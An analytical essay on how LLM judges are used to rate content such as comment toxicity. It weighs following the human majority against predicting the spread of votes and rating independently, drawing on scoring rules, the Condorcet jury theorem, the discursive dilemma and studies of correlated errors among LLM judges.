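Seeing other ratings can change a person's own. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who learn what others in their group have estimated typically move toward the more common values. The group then appears to agree, but on a value that may be far from the truth. This influence isn't always harmful. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that its effect depends partly on how the first estimates were distributed. An evaluator can easily keep an LLM judge independent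 in this sense by leaving other ratings out of the prompt.

A judge that has seen no ratings may still try to guess them. It could predict that most people would call the comment "toxic" and give that answer. A judge that guesses in this way does not count as an independent rater. Checking that a judge isn't guessing is harder than checking that it hasn't seen the ratings, because a model trained on human ratings may reproduce typical answers even when the prompt tells it to apply the rubric.

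Finally, raters who never communicate and never guess can still make the same mistakes. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who are more lenient on sunny days. The weather affects all of them, so even someone who knows whether the defendant is guilty should expect a second "innocent" vote more after seeing the first. Jurors who rely on the same misleading evidence can also make the same mistake.

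LLM judges' errors have many common causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no items wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 4 items. If they are both wrong on 15, the second judge adds much less information than an independent one would.

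Raters can share errors only if some answers are wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann set aside cases in which people's opinions determine what is correct. If "toxic" meant "what most raters call toxic", the majority could never be wrong, and a dissenting rater would be mistaken by definition.

### The aim and the yardstick

A judge's aim, meaning what it tries to do, often differs from the yardstick the evaluator uses to score it. Bavaresco and colleagues, for instance, mostly told models to apply the human raters' instructions but scored them on agreement with human labels.

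An ignorant forecaster can score better than an expert when the scoring rule doesn't match the quantity the expert forecasts. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated three people forecasting the price of a volatile asset. One knows how the price is generated and always forecasts its true mean. Another always says 5, and the third always says 0.05. The informed forecaster has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 22.73 and 7.61. But the person who always says 0.05 has a slightly lower average absolute error than the informed forecaster, at 0.96 against 0.97. This is because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median price was less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either announce the scoring rule in advance or ask for a specific quantity and choose a rule that fits it.

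The same mathematics applies to ratings. Suppose a judge has to give one number to the earlier summary that five people rated 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The evaluator compares that number with each person's rating and averages the loss. The 0–1 loss is 1 if the number differs from a person's rating and 0 if it matches. Absolute loss is the distance between the two, and squared loss is the square of that distance.

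| Judge's answer | 0–1 loss | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mode) | **0.6** | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 2 (median) | 0.8 | **1.4** | 3.0 |
| 2.6 (mean) | 1.0 | 1.52 | **2.64** |

Each column has a different winner, and the pattern is general:

- The 0–1 loss of an answer is 1 minus the share of people who gave it, so the best answer is the mode, the most common rating.
- Under absolute loss, raising the answer slightly brings it closer to everyone above it and takes it further from everyone below it. This helps as long as more people are above than below, so the best answer is the median.
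- Average squared loss equals the variance of the ratings plus (answer − mean)². The judge can't change the variance, so the best it can do is answer with the mean.

If the judge had to give a whole number, its best answer under squared loss would be 3, which none of the five people chose.

With only two ratings, the usual yardstick is agreement, which is 1 minus the 0–1 loss. Suppose 60% of a large population would call a comment toxic, and the judge says "toxic" with probability q. Its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person is

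agreement = 0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

The agreement rate rises steadily with q. A judge that always says "toxic" agrees with a random person 60% of the time, which is more often than people agree with one another. A judge that answers like a random person, saying "toxic" 60% of the time, agrees only 52% of the time. The earlier figure of 49% for pairs of the 20 raters is slightly lower because no rater is paired with themselves.

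Scoring against the majority label widens the gap. The judge that always says "toxic" now scores 100%, and the one that answers like a random person scores 60%. An independent judge also scores lower on both measures if it ever sides with the minority. Suppose 100 comments all have a 60-to-40 split, and a judge applying the rubric carefully reaches the majority's answer on 70 of them. It will agree with the majority label 70% of the time and with a random person 54%, compared with 100% and 60% for a judge that always gives the majority's answer.

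Measuring agreement with human raters moves a judge toward the majority only when developers use the score to select a model, revise a prompt or train the judge. For example, they might write ten prompts that all tell the judge to rate independently, then keep the one with the highest agreement. On contested items, that prompt's ratings will tend to be the closest to the majority's, even though none of the ten prompts mentions a majority.

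A different metric can reward a different aim. In the 60-to-40 case, an evaluator could let the judge answer with a probability and score it by squared loss, counting each "toxic" vote as 1 and each "not toxic" vote as 0. Answering 0.6 would then give an average loss of 0.24, while answering 1 would give 0.40. Squared loss therefore favors an honest estimate of how the raters' votes are distributed. It still doesn't reward applying the rubric well, because it uses only the votes.

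Omar and colleagues' main test checks whether a judge preserves what human raters have in common. In a simulation with two groups of raters, each with its own correct labels, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. For researchers who want to preserve different perspectives, they propose a variant that also fails a judge if it makes the panel's ratings too consistent.

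### What a judge thinks and what it expects others to say

Suppose a rater knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania but expects most people to say Philadelphia. If asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, the rater should answer "no" when rating independently and "yes" when following the majority. Knowing more about geography wouldn't change the second answer.

Drazen Prelec of MIT used the difference between these two questions in the Bayesian truth serum, a method he proposed in 2004 for encouraging honest answers when nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, explain that the method rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by

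log (actual share of votes / predicted share of votes)

An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Giving the answer everyone expects to be most common therefore brings no automatic advantage, and in theory people do best by answering honestly.

The 2017 paper uses the same two questions to look for the correct answer. It chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Prelec and colleagues use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital. Suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if it were, and 60% would say "yes" if it weren't. Suppose also that people know these two figures but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital. They start out thinking both possibilities are equally likely and treat their own first impression as evidence.

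1. Someone inclined to say "yes" gives a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, that Philadelphia is the capital. This person predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, will say "yes".
2. Someone inclined to say "no" gives a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and predicts that 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%, will say "yes".
3. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% of people actually say "yes". The average prediction was 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%.

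"No" received 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 27%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer. It is also the correct answer, although "yes" won the vote with 60%.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On the general knowledge items, people usually predicted a nearly even split, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

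The art questions show why a majority can do worse than its members. Art professionals know that most works are cheap, so they hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting the price above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional's vote reflects the same general knowledge about prices, so adding up the votes counts that knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule corrects for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to call a work expensive.

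All these questions had answers that the researchers could check, such as a biopsy result or a market price. Questions about toxicity often have no such answer. If 20 raters predict that 75% of the group will say "toxic" and only 60% do, "not toxic" is surprisingly popular. The eight raters who chose it may have noticed, for example, that the comment quotes a song. But the group may instead have overestimated how easily other people take offense, which isn't evidence about the comment. The method can therefore identify comments that deserve another look, but it can't establish whether they are toxic.

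An evaluator can ask an LLM judge both questions. The judge might call the example comment "not toxic" and predict that 65% of people will say "toxic". Those answers are consistent, and the evaluator can check the prediction against the votes and the rating against the rubric. If the judge gives only one label, the evaluator can't tell which question it answered.

### Testing the definitions on three cases

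A judge could learn from millions of forum comments to predict every vote on a new one exactly, without ever using the definition of toxicity. It would then track the majority perfectly on forum comments. If the site added voice messages, where tone matters, the judge's answers would become little better than guesses. It would now fail at all three aims, since there is still a fact about how people would rate a voice message. Under the aim of independent rating, however, it would already have been failing on forum comments, because it only copied the results of other people's reasoning. An evaluator could have exposed this earlier by changing the definition so that only personal insults count as toxic, because the judge would have kept giving its old answers.

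A better predictor would pass that test. To predict how people will vote under a new definition, it would have to work out what the definition implies, much as an independent rater does. Predicting the majority and rating independently therefore require many of the same abilities. They lead to different answers mainly when the judge predicts that most people will misread an item or use a different standard.

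Sarcasm can make the right label depend on the judge's task. Suppose someone posts "Brilliant work, as always" under a volunteer's failed project. Sixteen of 20 raters take it as praise and label it "not toxic", while four notice from the thread that it mocks the volunteer and label it "toxic". A judge that detects the mockery should still label the comment "not toxic" if its task is to follow the majority. When rating independently, it should choose "toxic" if it classifies the remark as cruel enough. When predicting the distribution of votes, it should put the share of "toxic" votes at 20%.

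It would be sensible for the judge to follow the majority of people who understood the comment, but the votes alone don't show who they are. Asking more LLM judges may not help either, because if they all take sarcasm literally, their agreement is no evidence that a remark was sincere. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of model. Literal reading may have caused this, but the data couldn't separate it from other possible causes, such as similar training.

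The majority and the distribution are as well defined for a truly borderline comment as for any other, because they depend only on how people vote. On some theories of vagueness, neither label is determinately correct, so an independent rater may have nothing further to discover. The judge should accept both ratings if the format allows it, and otherwise it needs a tie-breaking rule. For example, the site's operator could tell it to follow the majority in such cases and the rubric in all others. Without such an instruction, a judge that answers "not toxic" hasn't made an error just because 12 of 20 people chose "toxic". The evaluator can still check whether it gives the same answer to other equally blunt comments.

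## Arguments for following the majority, and the objections

Three main arguments support making an LLM judge follow the majority. First, some concepts may depend on how people react, in which case a judge has to learn the answer from people. Second, pooling ratings cancels individual mistakes. Third, a majority standard may be easier to predict and check than a judge's own reading of a rubric, and fairer to the people it affects.

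### Concepts that depend on human reactions

A joke that nobody would ever find funny isn't funny. Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if it applies to something because of how people respond to that thing. Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989, and the standard example is color. On a simple account,

x is red if and only if x would look red to normal observers in normal conditions

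Replacing "look red" with "seem offensive" gives an argument for following the majority:

1. A comment is offensive if and only if people of a certain kind would find it offensive in certain conditions.
2. The raters are people of that kind, and they rate comments in those conditions.
3. When raters disagree, the reaction of most of them settles the matter.

If all three premises are true, a judge that disagrees with the majority is wrong, however carefully it has reasoned.

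The usual objection to the first premise comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, people may take offense at a comment because they notice contempt in it. Their reaction is then evidence of something already in the comment, but such evidence can mislead, because people also take offense at remarks that don't deserve it, such as a polite correction.

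The definition in Civil Comments includes both a reaction, whether a comment would make someone want to leave, and an assessment, whether it is "unreasonable". The assessment seems to depend partly on the comment itself, since most readers could find a sound argument unreasonable. The first premise is therefore more plausible for "funny" or "pleasant" than for words that assess reasons.

The second premise requires a description of the right people and conditions. The philosopher Crispin Wright pointed out that this description must not amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right", because the formula would then be true of every concept, including "prime number", and we would learn nothing about offensiveness in particular from it. Paid raters may not fit a more informative description, since they often read comments one after another, outside the thread, and the comments are about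 other people.

There is a good case for asking the people a comment targets whether it is harmful. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of a targeted group can usually tell, because the comment would affect them most and they probably have the most relevant experience. These raters often disagree with the majority. The paper also cites evidence that pooled labels match the opinions of White raters better than those of Black raters, because typical rater pools include too few Black people.

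A small group has little influence on a majority vote. If 10% of raters belong to the targeted group, 59% of randomly chosen five-person panels will have no one from the group, and fewer than 1% will have a majority from it.

Fleisig and colleagues built a system to estimate the missing opinions. One model predicts which group a text targets. Another uses each rater's demographic details and answers to a short survey to predict how offensive they would find the text, on a scale from 0 to 4. The system's predictions of the mean rating among members of the targeted groups were off by 0.59 points on average, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. However, it identified the targeted groups exactly in only 58 of 100 texts that the researchers labeled by hand, and the language models it used are now very old. The experiment also did not measure how often a targeted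 group's opinion differs from the majority's.

Giving the targeted group the final say doesn't remove disagreement, because its members disagree too. Some comments set two groups against each other, for example by accusing one of harming the other, and both could claim to be the target. Fleisig and colleagues accept that dissenting raters are only sometimes better informed or more directly affected.

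The third premise is the weakest. The formula for "red" works because most people with normal eyesight agree about ripe tomatoes. If 12 normal people find a comment offensive and 8 equally normal people don't, we can't use the formula to tell which group is right. Fleisig and colleagues say that a text can truly be offensive to some people and not to others, which is a reason to predict the distribution of ratings and not just the majority.

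Following the majority is still practical when a task needs a single label. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) propose in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that when a task has no objective answer, evaluators should score a classifier by how well it matches one randomly chosen rater. Under this scoring, the majority label is the best single answer because it matches the most raters, even if it isn't the truth about the comment.

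This reply also implies that following the majority matters more when the majority is larger. If 90% of raters call a comment toxic, a judge that answers "not toxic" matches 10% of them instead of 90%. If 60% call it toxic, the same answer matches 40% instead of 60%. The loss of agreement is four times as large in the first case, but standard validation counts one error in each. The argument therefore gives only a weak reason to prefer the majority label when raters split 12 to 8.

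The argument from human reactions is strongest when a task asks how an audience will react and the raters resemble that audience. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 36 people rated how well ads for different types of product would fit at various points in a chatbot's answers. If most readers would find a hotel ad out of place in an answer about code, an LLM judge has little basis for rating it a good fit.

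### Pooling and the Condorcet jury theorem

Even when raters' reactions don't determine the correct answer, the majority's answer may be good evidence of it. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry, the theorem covers majority votes between two answers and makes simple assumptions about competence and independence.

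Suppose an odd number of raters vote, each with the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. If p is below one half, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

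probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3 × p² × (1 − p)

If p is 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. If p is 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. The effect grows with the number of raters:

| Number of raters | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

#### Is there a correct answer?

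As Dietrich (2008) notes, the theorem assumes that exactly one of the two answers is "objectively" correct. This assumption fails if a comment is truly borderline or if the raters' disagreement is faultless. Neither the 12 raters nor the 8 have then found the one correct answer, so it makes no sense to say that each rater has a 60% chance of being right. The assumption can still hold for an ambiguous comment, because context can settle its meaning and may leave only one correct answer.

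When there is no correct answer, the same arithmetic shows how reliably a panel's majority matches the population's. If 60% of a population would call a comment toxic, the majority of a random panel of three will call it toxic 65% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 will do so 98% of the time. Larger panels are therefore useful to someone who already wants a judge to follow the majority, but their reliability isn't a reason to want this.

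*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had five political scientists rate texts from two studies in their fields. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where LLMs agreed most, but only 60% on the texts where LLMs disagreed most. The sample was small, with ten texts of each kind per study, but if the disputed texts had correct answers that only expertise could reveal, the experts should have agreed on them more often.

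#### Are raters right more than half the time?

The competence assumption also fails if there is no correct answer, because competence means being likely to give the correct answer. Even if every borderline comment has a correct label, as the epistemic theory of vagueness holds, there is no reason to expect raters to label such comments correctly more than half the time. If each rater has exactly a one-half chance of being right, so does the majority of any odd number of raters.

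Raters can be competent overall but bad at rating a particular kind of comment. Suppose 80% of comments are ordinary, and each rater is right about them 80% of the time. The other 20% contain coded insults that most people miss, and each rater is right about these only 30% of the time.

| | Ordinary comments | Coded insults | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Majority of 3 | 90% | 22% | 76% |
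| Majority of 101 | About 100% | About 0% | About 80% |

Pooling raises overall accuracy from 70% to 80%, but the raters who recognize the coded insults now lose nearly every vote. An evaluator who checks only overall accuracy will think pooling has worked well.

#### Are the errors independent?

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the assumptions of competence and independence are in basic tension, which the same example illustrates. For any one comment, the raters' errors may be independent, but if the comment contains a coded insult, the raters aren't competent. For a comment chosen at random from the collection, each rater is right 70% of the time, but the votes are no longer independent. If the first rater is right, the comment is probably ordinary, so the chance that the second is also right rises to 76%. Dietrich compares several notions of probability and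 concludes that none justifies both assumptions at once.

A majority label can make a good judge look worse than a bad one. Resnick and colleagues prove that scoring two classifiers against a single rater can rank them correctly even when scoring them against a panel of three reverses the order. For example, suppose Judge A labels 100 comments correctly and Judge B labels them all incorrectly. Raters are right 90% of the time on 22 clear comments, but only 40% of the time on 78 misleading ones. If there are two possible labels and raters err independently, Judge A agrees with a single rater on an average of 51% of comments and Judge B on 49%, but against the majority of three raters, Judge A agrees on about 49% and Judge B on about 51%.

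| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Expected agreement with a single rater | 51% | 49% |
| Expected agreement with a majority of three | 49% | 51% |

This result requires an unusually misleading set of comments, but an evaluator with no correct answers to check against may not be able to tell how misleading they are.

#### Evidence on pooling

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* measured the effect of pooling on 14 political science tasks, with three human coders and 13 LLMs. Taking a majority vote among the LLMs raised agreement with individual people (measured by alpha) by 0.07 compared with the average LLM, similar to the 0.08 gain from pooling the people's labels instead. Some of the disagreement between people and LLMs therefore came from individual variation, which pooling reduces in either group. According to the paper, greater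 agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

Clearer instructions can help much more than pooling. For one task, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the three human raters rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

Pooling also can't cancel errors that all point in the same direction. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, takes the majority of nine LLM judgments on each criterion. This panel agreed with each of two human reviewers more often than a single judgment did. But it disagreed with one reviewer on 88 of 852 items, and was stricter on 86 of those. More judgments from the same panel would probably not make it less strict.

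*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the opposite bias. All four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether answers handled uncertainty appropriately. Approving an answer when at least two judges approved it gave a kappa of only 0.30 with that clinician, compared with 0.55 for the best single judge. Requiring all four judges to approve gave 0.56, probably because the stricter rule offset their leniency. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 50 items.

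Xu and colleagues compared a judge with human panels of different sizes using rater equivalence, a measure from Resnick and colleagues. It is the smallest number of people whose combined rating performs as well as the judge. In the advertising study, GPT-5 had a rater equivalence of about two, so it matched the group's average about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants did. It also matched the average of the other participants better than 29 of the 36 individuals did.

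Without such a measure, a judge's agreement with a panel is hard to interpret. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with the average of 16 managers' scores, while pairs of managers correlated at only 0.16 on average. We can't tell from this gap how many managers the judge could replace.

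In the advertising study, adding people to a panel brought it much closer to the group's average, but averaging several LLM judges helped only a little, perhaps because their errors were less independent. A panel of several people would have given an evaluator a better estimate of the group's opinion than GPT-5. Newer models might do better. The result also may not apply to other groups, because the participants were highly educated and recruited in China.

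The argument from pooling is strongest when a correct answer exists and people make different mistakes. Forecasting is an example, because events eventually show who was right. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 LLMs on 31 yes-or-no questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. Checking whether a summary gives the right date is similar. The argument is much weaker for the comment with the 12-to-8 split, because most of the eight would still say "not toxic" if asked again.

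### Predictability, checks and fairness

A third argument for the majority standard concerns the people affected by the ratings:

1. These people should be able to predict ratings, check them and receive fair treatment.
2. A majority standard makes this easier than a judge's own reading of the rubric.

Both premises have some support. Someone who is unsure about a comment can ask a few friends how it sounds before posting it. An auditor can recruit new raters and count their votes, but can't use a similar count to check whether a judge applied a rubric well. As for fairness, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions: it always gives a result, which may be a tie; it counts every voter equally; it treats the two options alike; and it lets a single changed vote break a tie.

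However, majority verdicts are least predictable on comments that divide people, which is where people most need to predict them. If 60% of a population would call a comment toxic, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time. Two panels of 101 will do so only 4% of the time, but few sites could afford panels of that size. An LLM judge that had learned the population's usual verdicts would be more consistent than small panels. A detailed rule can also be predictable, as Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests, since raters with detailed guidelines showed high agreement.

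A site can also use a rule to explain its decision. If it tells a commenter only that 12 of 20 people found their comment toxic, the commenter still doesn't know what to change.

May's conditions don't always fit rating tasks. Treating the two options alike means that removing a harmless comment counts the same as keeping a toxic one, which may not suit a children's site. A majority vote also gives the raters equal influence, but the people whose comments they rate usually have no vote.

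This can affect commenters who write in a dialect the raters don't know well. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which raters were less likely to call text in African American English offensive when they were told about the dialect or that the author was probably Black. The verdict on a comment can therefore depend on what the raters know about its author.

#### Permanent minorities and recruitment

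People often accept losing a vote because they may win the next one. But suppose 2 of every 20 raters belong to a group that recognizes an insult everyone else misses. They will lose every vote on that insult by 18 to 2. If a developer trains a judge on those votes and many sites use it, the judge will miss the insult on all of them.

Reserving jury seats for a particular group of raters, as in jury learning, can help, but it gives up the equal influence among raters that made a simple majority seem fair.

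The majority also depends on who was recruited. *Dealing with Disagreements* points out that older adults can have different views on aging from crowd workers, most of whom are younger. The majority of crowd workers may therefore judge a joke about old age differently from the majority of a site's users. A site can reduce this problem by recruiting raters from among its users and publishing who they were, although this costs more than using whoever is available.

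This argument works best when a community sets rules for itself, such as when a forum's members vote on what language to allow, because the raters, writers and readers are then mostly the same people. It works less well for grading student essays, because students who were given criteria can reasonably expect the grader to apply them, even if most people would have graded differently.

### When the majority contradicts itself

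"Follow the majority" can also give two different answers for the same comment. Suppose a site treats the three adjectives in the Civil Comments definition, "rude", "disrespectful" and "unreasonable", as separate criteria and calls a comment toxic if it meets at least one of them. Twenty raters apply the rule:

| Raters | Rude? | Disrespectful? | Unreasonable? | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
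| 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | No | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | **No, 16 to 4** | **No, 16 to 4** | **No, 16 to 4** | **Yes, 12 to 8** |

Each rater has applied the rule correctly. But if we take the majority answer to each question separately, the comment meets none of the criteria and is still toxic, which the rule doesn't allow. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

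In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the voting rule can't fully solve the problem. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of opinions from each person, count everyone equally, and decide every question the same way, using only the votes on that question. When the questions are logically connected, as the criteria and verdict are here, no such rule can always give complete and consistent answers.

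The contradiction can arise from ordinary voting patterns. If raters' opinions on the three criteria are unrelated, it will occur in a large group whenever each criterion has the support of between 21% and 50% of raters. In practice, people who find a comment rude often also find it disrespectful. The more the criteria overlap, the less often the contradiction will occur.

An evaluator can avoid the contradiction by choosing in advance which votes to count. Taking a majority on each criterion and then applying the rule makes the example comment "not toxic", while counting only the final verdicts makes it "toxic". *SLR-Eval* uses the first method. Its panel votes on each criterion separately, and the benchmark then combines the results into a score. If a judge is meant to follow the majority, the evaluator must specify which of these results it should predict.

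Counting votes on each criterion suits a site that has to give reasons for removing comments. If the site removed this comment, it could not name any criterion that most raters thought the comment met. Counting verdicts makes more sense if the site mainly wants to keep people from leaving, because 12 of the 20 might leave, even if for different reasons.

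## Arguments for an independent rater, and the objections

Suppose a 21st rater joins the 20 who split 12 to 8 and copies the majority. The vote becomes 13 to 8, which looks slightly more decisive but adds no information about the comment. A rater who read the comment and applied the definition would have added information, even by agreeing with the majority.

### What a separate opinion adds

Spelled out, the argument is:

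1. Another rating helps a panel only if it carries information that the existing ratings lack.
2. A copy of the majority carries none.
3. A rater who applies the rubric separately makes at least some different mistakes, so that rating does carry new information.

If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. Adding two votes that copy that verdict doesn't change the figure, but adding two more independent raters of the same quality raises it to 87%.

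Most raters are neither copies nor fully independent. If n raters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, then

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

This is the number of fully independent raters whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is σ² / n for n independent errors that each have variance σ². A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ.

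| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand raters are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent votes. Adding a tenth rater with the same correlation to a panel of nine raises the effective number from 2.14 to only 2.17. A tenth rater whose errors are unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.58.

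The second premise has an exception. A judge that has learned how thousands of people rate comments can add to what a panel of three shows about how those people would rate a comment. Its rating is redundant only if the panel already represents those people well.

One vote can change a verdict only where the panel is split by a single vote, so the effective number of votes also doesn't measure how useful a vote is. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, studied panels of LLMs that judge computer code and replaced one vote with a signal from a different source of evidence, such as running a test suite. The effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on decisions with a one-vote margin and not at all on the others. One independent judge could therefore often decide a 2-to-1 verdict but would not change a 12-to-8 verdict.

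### LLM judges share errors

The third premise is the doubtful one for LLMs, though researchers often assume it. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), for example, treated each LLM as an independent annotator and used a majority vote to label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election for hate speech, conspiracy theories and similar content. The LLMs in the best combinations agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, with an average alpha of 0.70 against 0.62. That could mean the LLMs were more careful, or that they made the same mistakes.

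Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much LLM judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an "error" whenever it departed from their majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had

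9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

Two other sets of 1,000 items gave 2.35 and 2.48. On the first set, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, as the Condorcet theorem assumes, the panel would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

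Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference, and better ways of combining the votes helped little. Mixing developers would probably help little too, because two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than two from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, found a bigger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat each of its members, so a panel can improve on a single model even when it amounts to only two or three independent votes.

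A defender of independent rating has a good reply to Kohli's main figure. If nine judges apply a rubric perfectly and the human majority misapplies it on 50 items, all nine will disagree with the majority on those 50 items. Their "errors" will have a correlation of 1, and the formula will count the nine judges as a single vote. Some of the overlap Kohli found could have arisen this way, since many of the items were contested.

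Human disagreement probably doesn't explain most of the judges' shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers with a fixed answer key, and there the panel had 1.99. Simulated panels of ten people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, but the simulation drew each label at random from the 100 human labels. A real panel of similar people might share more errors.

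The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but adding more judges has not solved the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* includes a test of 32 judges on 1,000 comments from Civil Comments, each with at least 50 human ratings. Together, the judges had 1.68 effective votes. The share of judges that rated a comment toxic was about as far from the human share as the share in a random sample of one or two people would have been.

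In the same paper, panels of the five or seven most accurate judges became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate when one or two members were replaced with weaker but less similar models. Those gains may be overstated, since the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, separated three kinds of agreement that evaluators often confuse. In their most informative test, five LLMs and three people per item rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores:

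| Quality rated | Two people | Two LLM judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality, which has checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On the last two qualities, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with one another. On task quality, the figure was 88%. An evaluator who looked only at the second column would have trusted the judges equally to rate acceptability and to rate it by people's own standard.

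The "geometry" pictures each rater's scores as an arrow. The smaller the angle between two arrows, the higher the correlation, and 90 degrees means no correlation. To compare judges fairly with people, Mukherjee and colleagues measured both against the average of two human raters. On acceptability, a third person was 64 degrees from that average and the typical judge was 75. Averaging judges together reduced the angle, but the researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would only bring it down to about 66.5 degrees.

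That last result is weaker than it may sound, because the estimate extrapolates from five judges and the gap on hallucinations almost disappears, with a limit of 64.6 degrees against 63.8 for a person. The bigger problem for a panel of LLMs is that a large ensemble only just approaches what one extra person achieves.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from scores whether judges miss something people notice or notice it and give it less weight. If the judges are giving it less weight, they might be applying the rubric better than the people. Their agreement with one another isn't evidence of that, because shared training could also produce it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that such overlap can extend even to a different type of model. On 92 health-related judgments that such a model got wrong, three LLM judges gave the same verdict as it did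 55.8% of the time, about twice the baseline rate of 27.5%.

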